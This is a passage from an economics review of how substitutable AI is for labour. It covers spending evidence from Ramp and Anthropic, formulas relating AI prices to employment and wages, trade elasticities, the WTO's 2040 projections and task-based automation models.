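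Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, has much better data on spending. Stevens works at Ramp, which manages expenses for businesses, and can see what thousands of firms paid to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr, and to OpenAI and Anthropic, from 2021 to 2025. Stevens groups firms by exposure, meaning the share of their spending that went to these marketplaces just before ChatGPT appeared. Relative to the least exposed firms, the most exposed cut the marketplaces' share of their spending by 15 percentage points and raised the AI providers' share by 0.8 points.

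Stevens divides one effect by the other and reports that the most exposed firms spent $0.03 more on AI for every $1 less they spent on freelancers. (Dividing the rounded effects gives about $0.05.) The figure for a less exposed group was $0.30, and Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between the two.

These figures are replacement rates, the extra spending on AI per $1 less spent on freelancers, and each is compatible with many elasticities. Suppose a firm's spending on freelancers falls from $100 to $50 while its spending on AI rises from $1 to $2.50. Its replacement rate is also $0.03, and its spending on AI relative to freelancers has risen fivefold. If the production function did not change, σ is 1 + ln 5 / ln(old relative price of AI / new relative price of AI), so it depends on how much that price fell.

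| Fall in AI's price relative to freelancers' pay | Implied σ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1.7 |
| 99% | 1.35 |
| None, but AI became able to do the work | No value fits |

The Ramp data contain no prices, so they cannot show which row applies. The last row is at least as plausible as the others, because before ChatGPT no chatbot on the market could have written most of what these firms paid freelancers to write.

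The replacement rate may also be too low. It leaves out any AI bought from Google or Microsoft and, as Stevens notes, the engineers and servers a firm needs to use AI. Sorting firms by their spending in a single quarter is another problem, because some of the most exposed firms were probably in the middle of an unusually large freelance project and would have cut back anyway. Stevens finds that spending by the most exposed firms had already fallen significantly between late 2021 and early 2022, though the later drop was much larger and lasted.

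Across all the firms, the marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the AI providers' share rose from zero to 2.85 percent. The AI providers' share rose more than five times as much as the marketplaces' share fell, so most of the money for AI must have come from elsewhere. Demand is also not falling for every kind of freelance work. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports that AI-related jobs on Upwork involve larger projects and more hours than other jobs, at about the same hourly rate. This comparison between kinds of job does not show that AI created the extra work.

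Anthropic (2025) compared the tasks for which customers used its Claude models through its programming interface. Among otherwise similar tasks, those that cost 1 percent more had 0.29 percent less use. In a two-input CES function, the response of AI use to its own price equals σ times labour's share of cost if output is constant. Output is not constant in these data, and a task can cost more simply because it needs more text, so the 0.29 figure is weak evidence that σ is low. Anthropic calls the analysis preliminary.

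*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) used price changes over time to estimate how the number of tokens per request responds to price. The estimated elasticity was −0.12, −0.11 or +0.19, depending on the statistical instruments. It is not yet clear from these data whether AI use rises or falls with its own price, even though estimating this requires no data on workers.

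### Whom and when the estimates describe

The studies differ in what they count as AI, as well as in place and period.

| Study | What it compares | Population | Period | What counts as AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luduvice and Pinheiro | AI with graduates and equipment | US economy | 1963–2024, AI conditions from 2013 | All computers and peripherals |
| Bontadini and colleagues | ICT with labour and other capital | Nine industries in 12 countries | 1998–2007 and 2011–2019 | Software and ICT equipment |
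| Whitfill and Wu | Computing power with employees | Four AI companies | 2014–2024 | Chips for research |
| Katz and Jung | Groups of workers; labour with physical capital | 67 countries | 2017–2025 | Visits to AI websites |
| Stevens | Spending on AI and on freelancers | Ramp customers that hired freelancers online in 2022 | 2021–2025 | Payments to OpenAI and Anthropic |

All these samples end by September 2025, and most of the AI use in them consisted of people asking a chatbot questions. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) dates the shift to agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, using records from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of AI models. Agents first appear in those records in January 2025 and accounted for only 8.2 to 8.7 percent of tokens between June and September of that year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence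 Capital* finds that coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October. An elasticity estimated on the earlier data describes a technology that mostly needed a person to ask for each step.

An estimate depends on which firms it covers as much as on when it was made. In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) treat AI as a technology with a fixed cost for each task, such as the cost of training or fine-tuning, so whether AI is cheaper than a worker depends on how much of the task there is to do. Their economic model, which they apply to computer vision, produces the elasticity between AI and labour instead of taking it as a constant. If they are right, a large insurer and a small clinic could respond very differently to the same prices for AI and labour, and an estimate from one would not apply to the other.

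The estimate of 0.89 is the easiest of these figures to put into a CGE model, but it applies only to the nest in which Luduvice and Pinheiro estimated it. In a model that nests AI with all labour, the same value could easily make AI a substitute for graduates at constant output rather than a complement.

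## From cheaper AI to jobs and wages across sectors and borders

Even if 0.89 were the right elasticity for AI, employment in an industry would still depend on how much more its customers buy and on whether its competitors adopt AI too. Wages across the economy would also depend on the model's closure.

### Jobs in one industry

Suppose the price of AI changes by a small percentage p while wages stay the same. If AI makes up a share θ of the industry's costs, the cost of a unit of output changes by θp percent, and competition makes the product's price change equally. Customers then change their purchases by −ηθp percent, where η is the price elasticity of demand for the product. Firms change the labour they use per unit of output by σθp percent. Employment is labour per unit times output, so it changes by

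θ(σ − η)p percent.

This is the source of the earlier rule that cheaper AI reduces employment if σ is larger than η. AI's cost share affects the size of the change but not its direction.

With a cost share of 5 percent and σ = 2, halving the price of AI (a change of −0.69 in logarithms) lowers employment by about 5 percent if η is 0.5 and raises it by about 3.5 percent if η is 3. This calculation holds AI's share at 5 percent, but at σ = 2 the share grows to 9.5 percent as the price falls. For large price changes, the calibrated share form gives an exact formula,

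L/L̄ = (c/c̄)^(σ−η),

where c/c̄ is unit cost relative to the base year. The exact figures are a fall of 7 percent and a rise of 5 percent. The table applies the formula to the same price cut at other elasticities.

| Change in employment | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 0 | +1.5% | +7.7% |
| σ = 1 | −1.7% | 0 | +7.2% |
| σ = 2 | −7.1% | −4.8% | +5.0% |
| σ = 4 | −29.5% | −25.9% | −9.5% |

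At η = 3, it hardly matters whether σ is 0.5 or 2, but at σ = 2, raising η from 0.5 to 3 turns job losses into gains. Cheaper AI can also reduce employment when AI and labour are gross complements. For example, if σ is 0.5 and people buy almost the same number of tax returns whatever the price, tax preparation loses jobs. Market power makes job losses more likely, because a firm that passes on only half of its cost saving gets only half of the extra sales.

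Ross, McGregor and Swales (2024), in *Labour market dynamics in the era of technological advancements*, apply similar reasoning to technology that makes one group of workers more productive, as an AI assistant for lawyers might. In their version, σ is the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers, η is the elasticity of demand for labour as a whole, and q is the more productive group's share of the wage bill. For each 1 percent gain in that group's productivity, employment in the other group changes by q(η − σ) percent. (The paper prints 1 − q instead of q, but this does not affect the sign.) Employment in the group itself changes by

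σ(1 − q) + ηq − 1 percent,

where the −1 reflects the smaller number of people needed for the same work. In Germany skilled workers receive 56 percent of wages, and Ross and colleagues set σ at 1.5. A technology that helps skilled workers then raises their employment if η exceeds 0.61, but it raises the employment of unskilled workers only if η exceeds 1.5. Between those values, augmenting one group costs the other group jobs.

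### Competitors abroad

An industry that competes with imports faces a higher η than the market as a whole, because it can take customers from foreign producers. Most trade models represent this by following Paul Armington, who in 1969 treated the same kind of good from different countries, such as French and Chilean wine, as imperfect substitutes. The Armington elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of domestic to imported purchases when their relative price changes by one percent.

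Suppose home producers supply a share s of their market and cut their price by 1 percent. The average price in the market falls by s percent, so buyers purchase more of the product from all sources, by s times the market's elasticity of demand. Home products also become 1 − s percent cheaper relative to the average, which shifts purchases towards them by 1 − s times the Armington elasticity. Home producers therefore face

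η ≈ (1 − s) × Armington elasticity + s × market elasticity.

If the home industry has 70 percent of the market, the Armington elasticity is 4 and the market elasticity is 0.5, then η is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.55. Most of this comes from customers won from foreign rivals. If the rivals also adopt AI and cut their prices by the same amount, relative prices do not change and η falls to 0.5. The table shows how employment in the home industry changes when AI again starts at 5 percent of costs and its price halves.

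| Who adopts the cheaper AI | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Home producers only | +2% | −2% |
| Home and foreign producers | −2% | −7% |
| Foreign producers only | −4% | −5% |

A study of the first firms or countries to adopt AI could therefore find job gains that disappear once everyone has adopted it. The last two rows show that an industry which falls behind loses even more jobs at σ = 1, which is a common argument for adoption, but not at σ = 2. Once foreign rivals have adopted AI, following them saves jobs at home only if σ is below about 1.55, although it lowers prices for customers either way.

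Estimates of the Armington elasticity vary by product and method. Ross and colleagues used 2.7 for every industry, a value that earlier research obtained by averaging over many statistical models. They then repeated their long-run simulations with values from 0.7 to 3.7. At 0.7, skilled employment fell whichever group had become more productive and whatever they assumed about migration.

*AI Meets Trade*, a study for the OECD by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), uses a separate trade elasticity for each sector. The values come from a 2015 paper by Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro, who measured how trade responded to tariffs. The elasticities are higher for uniform products such as petroleum than for differentiated ones such as cars. Tariffs apply to goods, so this method does not directly measure the elasticity for finance, software or consulting, where Filippucci and colleagues expect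 AI to have its largest effects.

Their model covers 76 countries and 45 sectors. AI enters as a rise in each sector's productivity, which they calculate by multiplying the gains observed in individual tasks, the sector's exposure to AI and the projected share of firms that adopt it. In the central scenario, AI adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in real income per person in OECD countries over ten years. Countries with little adoption, such as Mexico and Colombia, are near the bottom of this range.

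Filippucci and colleagues also ran the model once for each country, assuming that every country except that one adopts AI. The median OECD country then gains only about 0.03 points a year. Its consumers still get cheaper imports, but its producers lose sales at home and abroad, which offsets nearly all the benefit. The loss of competitiveness subtracts about 0.2 points a year for the United Kingdom, with its large financial sector, and Israel, with its software exports.

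These results concern income. The model holds employment constant in every country, so it could not have produced a fall in total employment. It also has no elasticity between AI and labour. Its elasticity of 0.6 between capital and labour comes from Oberfield and Raval's work on manufacturing, and AI raises the productivity of both inputs equally. Filippucci and colleagues say they do not model whether AI replaces or complements people, and that the distributional effects may differ between the two cases.

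### AI work and human work as two varieties

A modeller could also use Armington's function to treat AI work and human work as two varieties of one service. Clients would divide their spending between legal advice from people and legal advice from AI, much as they do between French and Chilean wine. The formulas are the same as for AI and labour inside a firm, but the elasticity, written ε here, describes customers' preferences instead of how firms produce. Trade models already contain these equations. The approach suits services that AI can supply from start to finish.

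It assumes that customers will always regard AI and human work as different. If ε is 4, the 90 percent price cut in the earlier example raises AI's share of spending from 1 to 91 percent, and a further halving raises it to about 99 percent, so the human share shrinks but never reaches zero. If ε is below one, the human share grows as AI gets cheaper. Choosing ε therefore means forecasting how long customers' preferences will last, and past trade in goods offers little guidance on that.

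People may choose human work because it is better or because they value the fact that a person did it. *Creative destruction* (2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these motives. People working with AI agents compete against fully automated producers to sell computer games, and the experimenters vary what buyers know about human involvement. If buyers pay more for human work only when they know about it, they have an intrinsic preference for it, which a fixed weight in an Armington function could represent. If they pay more without knowing, the human version is better, and the weight would have to change whenever a new AI model narrowed the difference in quality. Even a clear result for computer games might not apply to medicine or accounting.

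*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) discusses whether economic growth would be limited if people went on preferring human providers for services such as therapy and teaching. In its pessimistic case, such services make up a quarter of the economy, and the elasticity of substitution between them and everything else is one third. Output still grows roughly tenfold. In a simple version of the calculation, AI supplies the other three-quarters of the economy without limit and all workers move into the remaining quarter. Four times as many people then work there, and the CES function gives an eightfold rise in total output. Everyone in this example still has a job, but only because it assumes that people's preferences never change and that every worker can become a therapist or a teacher.

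In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), clients compare services by quality and price, and an AI-only service competes with firms that can offer something better because they know their clients. Suppose clients value such a firm's advice at 1.5 times the value of generic AI advice. If the generic advice costs $100, the firm can charge up to $150. If the price of generic advice falls to $70, the firm can charge at most $105, and it loses all its clients if its costs are still $120. Under an Armington function, it would keep some of them. Cheaper AI may also cut the firm's own costs, since it uses AI too, so the outcome depends on how much of its cost is labour.

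### How the closure determines the wage

So far, wages have stayed the same. In a full CGE model they adjust, and the closure largely determines how. Suppose an economy has one type of labour and constant returns to scale, and investors supply as much capital as firms want at a fixed return. In equilibrium, unit cost must equal the price of output, so if that price stays at one, the changes in input prices must cancel out:

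s_L × (change in wage) + s_K × (change in capital rental) + s_A × (change in AI price) = 0,

where s_L, s_K and s_A are the cost shares of labour, physical capital and AI. The rental does not change, because the return is fixed. The change in the wage is therefore

−(s_A/s_L) × (change in AI price).

Cheaper AI raises the wage. σ does not appear in the formula, but it matters for large price cuts because it determines how the cost shares change as the price falls. The table shows the wage after the price of AI halves in an economy where AI accounts for 5 percent of costs and labour for the rest.

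| σ | Change in the wage |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | +3.1% |
| 1 | +3.7% |
| 2 | +5.6% |
| 4 | +16.6% |

The value of σ that causes the largest job losses in a single industry at a fixed wage also causes the largest wage increase in the whole economy. In both cases, a high σ means that firms save more by switching to AI. The industry calculation does not follow displaced workers after they leave, whereas in the economy-wide calculation firms compete for workers and bid up the wage until it absorbs the whole saving.

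The conclusion also holds with many industries, because labour is the only input whose supply cannot grow. Cheaper AI lowers the prices of goods, including the capital goods that firms use to make other goods, relative to the wage. At σ = 4, however, no finite wage balances the example's equation once the price of AI has fallen by 63 percent, because firms could then make a profit without any workers. Investors could not go on supplying capital at a fixed return in such an economy.

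With several types of labour, the zero-profit condition restricts only the average wage. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* includes the replaceable and complementary workers introduced earlier, and a third group who produce only final goods and whom AI cannot replace. The paper's production functions are Cobb–Douglas, except that AI and replaceable workers are perfect substitutes. The third group therefore always receives the same share of output, so its pay rises when more productive AI raises output.

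Because AI costs the same as the workers it replaces, the zero-profit condition for final goods holds a weighted average of the three log wages constant. Complementary workers gain relative to replaceable ones, so the wage of replaceable workers must fall, even though total pay rises.

As shown earlier, the wage can also fall when physical capital is fixed, and it always does if AI is a perfect substitute for labour. In that case, as *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* points out, the rental price of AI falls along with the wage. The owners of physical capital gain. If investors can add physical capital until its return falls back to its original level, the wage also returns to its original level.

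Unemployment is another exception. In Ross and colleagues' model of Germany, workers have less bargaining power when unemployment is high. If the unemployment rate of skilled workers rises by a tenth, from 4 to 4.4 percent, their real wage falls by about 1.5 percent. Ross and colleagues made skilled workers 3.5 percent more productive in all 25 industries and solved the model under several closures. The results show how much the closure matters, although a rise in skilled workers' productivity is not the same as a fall in the price of AI.

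| Closure | GDP | Employment | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short run, capital and labour force fixed | +1.10% | −0.28% | −0.61% |
| Long run, no migration | +2.55% | +0.37% | +0.98% |
| Long run, skilled migration | +4.41% | +1.80% | +0.42% |
| Long run, free migration | +4.89% | +2.51% | 0 |

Every row uses the same elasticities. In the short run, firms cannot expand much without more capital, so they need fewer people. Once they have invested, employment and wages rise. With free migration, workers arrive from abroad until the real wage returns to its old level, and the labour force grows exactly as much as employment. Unskilled employment stays below its starting level for 5 to 12 years, depending on migration.

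Autor and Kausik consider a different change, in which technology lowers labour's share of income while capital per worker stays the same. They estimate that this would raise average wages in all twelve countries they studied, and that the falling share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019. However, these estimates appear to depend on their choice of unit for capital. If σ is 1, the wage in their function is proportional to λk^(1−λ), where λ is labour's share and k is capital per hour of work. A lower λ then raises the wage only if λ ln k exceeds 1, and the value of ln k changes with the unit of capital.

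With a labour share of 0.6 and $200 of capital per hour, λ ln k is about 3.2, so a lower labour share raises the wage. Counting the same capital in thousands of dollars makes k 0.2 and its logarithm negative, so a lower share reduces the wage. Their estimate of σ for the United States, 0.92, is close enough to 1 for the problem to remain. Their theorem that some labour share maximises wages does not depend on units in this way, but it does not show whether today's share is above or below that level.

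### Imported AI and informal work

Many countries import most of their AI. The formula θ(σ − η) is the same for a firm whether its AI provider is domestic or foreign, but a foreign provider's wages and profits go abroad, and the country has to pay for the imports. Trade statistics understate these imports. Filippucci and colleagues give the example of a French company that buys services from Microsoft's French subsidiary, which statisticians record as a domestic purchase. They cite an estimate that services supplied through local subsidiaries amount to nearly twice the recorded trade in services.

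When they corrected for this, the income gains from foreign AI rose only slightly. The error could matter more in a model that treats AI services as a separate product. That model's Armington function would start with too small a share of imports, so a fall in the price of foreign AI would have too little effect on domestic firms.

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* models an economy that imports all its AI and has half its workers in informal jobs. Formal firms combine AI with labour and physical capital and sell at world prices. Informal firms use only labour and sell domestically. Workers move freely between the two sectors, so both pay the same wage, and people who lose formal jobs take informal ones instead of becoming unemployed.

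*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* simulates a temporary 1 percent fall in the price of AI. With σ = 1.5, formal employment falls, which the paper attributes to AI replacing workers, while informal employment and the real wage rise. With σ = 0.8, formal and informal employment both rise, the real wage rises more, and investment responds about twice as strongly.

The paper's own equations suggest another cause. Formal firms can sell as much as they like at the world price, so only their physical capital limits their expansion in the short run. Since capital receives 40 percent of formal output, the elasticity of demand for AI and labour together is 1/0.4 = 2.5, which takes the place of η. At an unchanged wage, cheaper AI therefore increases formal employment as long as σ is below 2.5. Formal employment can fall at σ = 1.5 only because the wage rises. Households spend part of their higher income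 on informal services, and informal firms draw workers from formal ones. This is a much less worrying reason for informal work to grow than displacement by AI, and it explains why the wage rises at the same time.

The comparison between the two values of σ also has a calibration problem. The paper gives AI a weight of 0.1 in both simulations but, as shown earlier, the same weight implies different cost shares at different elasticities. The paper's equation for the long-run wage implies that AI accounts for about 5 percent of spending on AI and labour when σ is 1.5, and about 13 percent when σ is 0.8. By the wage formula above, a permanent 1 percent fall in the price of AI would therefore raise the wage by about 0.05 percent when σ is 1.5 and 0.15 percent when σ is 0.8. With equal cost shares, the two increases would be almost identical, so at least part of the apparent benefit of complementarity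 comes from AI's larger initial cost share.

### The WTO's projections to 2040

The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) contains projections from a world model in which a separate AI services sector uses capital and labour to take over tasks from workers. Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025) describe the model in *Through the looking glass*. In their four scenarios, which differ in how far less prepared economies catch up, AI raises world GDP by up to 13.2 percent over 15 years compared with a baseline without it. The largest increase is about 0.8 percent a year, within the range Filippucci and colleagues found for individual countries.

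The projected effect on trade is larger, at 34 to 37 percent by 2040. The WTO attributes it to lower trade costs, the growth of tradable AI services and faster productivity growth in sectors that trade heavily. The lower trade costs are assumed, and several of the assumptions come from a business survey. One is that AI will cut translation-related costs by 25.5 percent.

The WTO slide deck *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all* shows how the gains are divided in the scenario with the least catching up. The table combines these figures with ranges from the report.

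| | Real income gain | Share of tasks AI takes over | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled workers | 7.2% | about 3% | +3 to 4% |
| Medium-skilled workers | 2.8% | 7 to 9% | +1 to 2% |
| High-skilled workers | 3.4% | 7 to 9% | +1 to 2% |
| Capital | 17.6% | | |

Low-skilled workers gain the most because AI takes over fewer of their tasks, while higher output increases demand for all workers. High-skilled wages therefore fall by 3 to 3.7 percent relative to low-skilled wages. This ranking depends on the WTO's exposure measure, which rates professional and managerial work as the most exposed to AI and manual work as the least.

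The large gain for capital depends on the model's closure, which fixes the savings rate. Investment therefore does not increase enough to bring the return on capital back down, and the rental price of capital rises by about 14 percent relative to the average wage. The WTO acknowledges that other modelling approaches could give a different result.

By a rough calculation, a different assumption about saving could triple the wage increase from the same technology. In the scenario with the least catching up, the average real wage rises by about 4 percent and the rental price of capital by 17.6 percent. If capital receives a third of income, these figures imply a productivity gain of about 17.6/3 + 4 × 2/3, or 8.5 percent. If investors added capital until its rental price returned to its starting level, workers would receive the whole gain, and the average wage would rise by about 13 percent.

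The rental price of capital rises by 15 to 16 percent relative to wages in economies that export AI, and by 12 to 13 percent in those that import it. The rise is larger in the exporters because producing AI services takes a lot of capital. A country that imports its AI therefore avoids part of the shift towards capital, but it also has less of the industry that earns the high returns.

The projected job gains depend on how much AI services grow. The WTO warns that if they grew more than the scenarios assume, both employment and real wages would fall for medium- and high-skilled workers. Bekkers and colleagues also find that the distributional effects depend on AI's long-run growth rate and on how far the factors of production complement each other. The productivity assumptions start from estimates published in 2024, before companies used AI agents on any scale, so growth could realistically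 be faster than the model assumes.

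## Automation as a change in who does which task

Lennox and Dixon point out that the WTO's economists impose the share of tasks that AI takes over instead of letting it respond to technology and prices. A task model can explain this share. It divides production into many tasks, such as designing, welding and painting a car, and assigns each to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, σ, is then a result of the model, and automation is distinct from a fall in the price of machines.

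### From tasks to a CES function

Restrepo, who developed much of the current theory with Daron Acemoglu, builds on a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira in which machines take over tasks from workers. Within a task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, because a robot that can weld a car door does the same job as a welder. Tasks are harder to substitute for one another, because extra welding does not make up for missing paint. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ_task, measures how far a firm can make up for less of one task with more of another.

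In the simplest case, one unit of AI capital (A) or of labour (L) completes one unit of any task. Machines do a fraction m of all tasks and people do the rest. The firm spreads its AI capital evenly over the machines' tasks, so each gets A/m, and its labour evenly over the others, so each gets L/(1 − m). Combining the tasks in a CES function with ρ = (σ_task − 1)/σ_task gives

Y = [m(A/m)^ρ + (1 − m)(L/(1 − m))^ρ]^(1/ρ),

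and collecting the terms in m gives

Y = [m^(1−ρ) A^ρ + (1 − m)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

This is the familiar CES function of AI and labour, except that its weights now depend on the fraction of tasks that machines do. Spending on AI relative to labour is

rA/(wL) = (m/(1 − m)) × (w/r)^(σ_task − 1).

When the price of AI, r, falls, the second factor changes and the firm moves along its production function. Automation raises m, which changes the first factor and shifts the function.

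When σ_task is one, labour's share of cost is 1 − m, as in the main model of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026). At other values of σ_task, this share also depends on the wage and the cost of machines. The paper warns against confusing σ_task with the elasticity between capital and labour within a task, which is infinite for any task that machines can do.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* confuses the weights with the elasticity. It states that task models reduce to a CES function whose elasticity, σ, depends on the share of automated tasks, so that σ represents automation directly. In the derivation above, that share determines the weights. Raising σ to represent automation would change nothing at base-year prices, because a calibrated CES function reproduces the base year at any σ.

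Two limits determine m. *Back to the Surplus* (2022), which follows a 2018 model by Acemoglu and Restrepo, arranges tasks along a line, with machines doing all those below a threshold. One limit is the number of tasks that existing technology can mechanise, and the other is the point at which a machine and a worker cost the same. If technology is the tighter limit, a small change in the price of machines does not change who does what, and σ equals σ_task. If cost is the tighter limit, cheaper machines also take over tasks at the margin, and σ is higher. An economy's σ can therefore rise when cost replaces technology as the tighter limit, even if the tasks themselves do not change.

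New tasks for people have the opposite effect. In *Back to the Surplus*, they replace older tasks, so the total number of tasks stays the same and m falls when people do the new ones. If new tasks appear as quickly as machines take over old ones, m stays constant.

### Cheaper machines compared with newly automated tasks

Suppose machines do 10 percent of an activity's tasks, at half the cost of a worker. The table compares two changes, with the wage held fixed. In one, the price of machines halves again. In the other, the price stays the same and machines take over another 10 percent of the tasks.

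| σ_task | Labour share at the start | Labour share after price cut | Labour share after automation | Unit cost after price cut | Unit cost after automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.7% | 94.7% | 85.0% | −4.2% | −5.9% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% | −6.7% | −6.7% |
| 2 | 81.8% | 69.2% | 66.7% | −15.4% | −8.3% |

The price cut raises or lowers labour's share depending on σ_task, but automation lowers it in every row because the term m/(1 − m) in the formula for relative spending rises with m whatever the elasticity. When σ_task is one, the two changes reduce cost by exactly the same amount, but the price cut leaves labour's share unchanged while automation lowers it by ten percentage points.

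Restrepo separates two effects of automation. In the displacement effect, workers lose the tasks that machines take over. In the productivity effect, the activity becomes cheaper, which raises output and the demand for the remaining tasks. A cheaper version of a machine that firms already use has a productivity effect but no displacement effect of this kind.

The distinction changes the earlier rule for jobs in an industry, which compared σ with the price elasticity of demand, η. After automation, employment changes by roughly

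(η − σ_task) × cost saving − share of workers' tasks lost.

In the table's middle row, the price cut preserves jobs if η is at least 1. After automation, η has to be at least 2.7 to preserve them, because sales growth must also make up for the lost tasks.

The wage depends on how many machines are available. With a fixed stock of machines, the function above gives

w = [(1 − m) × Y/L]^(1/σ_task).

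Displacement lowers 1 − m, and higher productivity raises Y. For a given gain in output, σ_task changes the size of the effect on the wage but not its direction. In the middle row's example, firms with a fixed stock of machines would stop automating at 18 percent of tasks, because spreading the machines over more tasks makes them as expensive as workers. Output rises by 2.6 percent and the wage falls by 6.7 percent. If investors instead supply more machines at the original rental price, firms automate the full 20 percent and the wage rises by 9 percent. Labour's share of income falls in both cases.

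When there are several groups of workers, automation can lower some groups' wages even when the average wage rises. According to Restrepo, a group's real wage falls only if its members cannot easily move to other tasks and the cost saving from automation is small. If they can move easily, other workers share the loss, and if the saving is large, growth in output outweighs it. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" technologies for machines that are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace, so that workers lose tasks while output hardly grows.

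Evidence on industrial robots fits the theory. Restrepo reports that when an American industry went from no robots to ten per thousand workers, its value added rose by 12.5 percent, its employment fell by 6.25 percent and its labour share fell by 5 percentage points. Robots, other dedicated machinery and specialised software account for half of the decline in labour's share across American industries between 1987 and 2016. These figures come from comparing industries, so they are evidence of the displacement effect but cannot show what happened to total employment.

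*Burning the Bridge* (2026) models AI agents taking over tasks in a country where the wage is already at the lowest level workers will accept, so displaced people lose paid hours instead of taking a pay cut. Under these assumptions, extending agents to more tasks in industries that do not trade lowers domestic income at every positive value of the elasticity σ_task. The paper checks this numerically for values from 0.5 to 2, using invented economies, but does not show that any real country meets the assumptions.

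### When σ measures how abilities are spread

So far we have assumed that machines are equally good at every task they can do. In reality, AI may draft a letter in seconds but struggle to arrange a meeting. If the productivity of both people and machines varies across tasks in a particular way, the whole activity again has a CES production function, with a σ that does not depend on σ_task.

Suppose the productivities of machines and workers vary between tasks according to independent Fréchet distributions, which have a long tail of very high values. The probability that a machine's productivity in a task is below z is exp(−T_A × z^(−α)), and the probability for a worker is exp(−T_L × z^(−α)). T_A and T_L set the general level of productivity for machines and workers, while the shape parameter α sets how much productivity varies between tasks, with a smaller α meaning larger differences.

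A firm gives a task to a machine if the rental price divided by the machine's productivity is less than the wage divided by the worker's. The fraction of tasks that go to machines is then

m = T_A r^(−α) / [T_A r^(−α) + T_L w^(−α)].

The Fréchet distribution has the convenient property that, once each task has gone to the cheaper side, the tasks done by machines cost the same on average as those done by people. The machines' share of spending is therefore also m, and

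rA/(wL) = (T_A/T_L) × (w/r)^α.

In a CES function, relative spending changes with the price ratio raised to the power σ − 1. Setting this exponent equal to α gives σ = 1 + α. The unit cost also has the CES form and is proportional to [T_A r^(−α) + T_L w^(−α)]^(−1/α). This requires only that α exceed σ_task − 1. Otherwise, firms could concentrate on the few tasks with extreme productivity, and the average would not be finite.

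The table illustrates what α means, with tasks ranked by how productive machines are relative to people. It compares the tasks a quarter and three-quarters of the way up this ranking, then shows the effect of halving the price of AI when machines initially do 10 percent of tasks.

| α | σ | Machines' relative productivity, upper task compared with lower | Tasks done by machines after price halves (from 10%) |
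|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 81 times as high | 13.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 9 times as high | 18.2% |
| 3 | 4 | 2.1 times as high | 47.1% |

A cut in the price of machines moves a lot of work from people to machines when their relative abilities are similar across tasks, but little when machines are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, because few tasks are then close to the point where machines and people cost the same.

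σ is therefore stable only if the spread of abilities is stable. If AI becomes twice as productive at every task, the effect is the same as halving its price, and the old σ still applies. Uneven progress, such as faster gains in programming than in plumbing, is not equivalent to any single price cut. σ falls if AI improves mainly at tasks where it was already strong, because the spread widens, and rises if AI catches up where it was weak.

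In the Fréchet case, σ must be above one because α is positive, but most of the estimates for ordinary capital reviewed earlier are below one, as is the 0.89 that Luduvice and Pinheiro estimated for AI. The Fréchet case assumes that machines can do any task at a low enough price. An elasticity below one suggests that machines cannot do many of the tasks at all, or that very few tasks are near the margin, so that σ stays close to a low σ_task.

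Other assumptions about the spread of abilities can produce a σ below one. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), firms differ in how effectively they can use AI, and the paper derives the distribution of output across firms that makes the whole economy follow a CES function with σ below one. Substitution then comes from the mix of firms, an idea that goes back to Hendrik Houthakker's 1955 work.

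Substitution between two methods is also easier when the tasks that suit one tend to suit the other, because more tasks are then near the margin between them. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) applies this to occupations. In its model, workers' productivity is more closely correlated in similar occupations, so the elasticity of substitution varies with the distance between two occupations and a single σ cannot describe every pair.

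### Doubling AI's weight or halving its price

Luduvice and Pinheiro simulate both kinds of change, since they say a higher weight on AI can represent AI performing more tasks. The table shows their long-run results in more detail.

| | Double the weight | Halve the price | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capital | +81% | +89% | +245% |
| Output | −1.9% | +1.0% | 0.0% |
| Graduate wage relative to other workers' (initially 1.82) | 1.73 | 1.85 | 1.78 |
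| Graduates' consumption | −5.0% | +1.8% | −1.7% |
| Other workers' consumption | −0.7% | +0.4% | 0.0% |

The stock of AI capital is nearly the same in the first two simulations, but output moves in opposite directions, and so does the pay gap between graduates and other workers. Doubling the weight also displaces conventional equipment, which loses value when production relies less on the graduates and machines it is used with.

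Luduvice and Pinheiro attribute the fall in output to greater reliance on a scarce input. This explanation assumes that AI and the composite of graduates and equipment are poor substitutes, and their robustness test undermines it. When they raised σ to 1.20 and then 1.49, making the two inputs substitutes, doubling the weight reduced output slightly more, by 2.0 and 2.1 percent respectively.

The task model offers a better explanation. In the function derived above, a higher m raises output if a machine does a task more cheaply than a worker and lowers it if the machine costs more, whatever the value of σ_task. A fall in output therefore means that the economy has given tasks to the more expensive method. Even at half the price, doubling the weight eliminates a 1 percent gain in output. Giving tasks to the more expensive method fits Luduvice and Pinheiro's other interpretation, chief executives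 promoting AI, much better than it fits automation, which firms adopt to cut costs.

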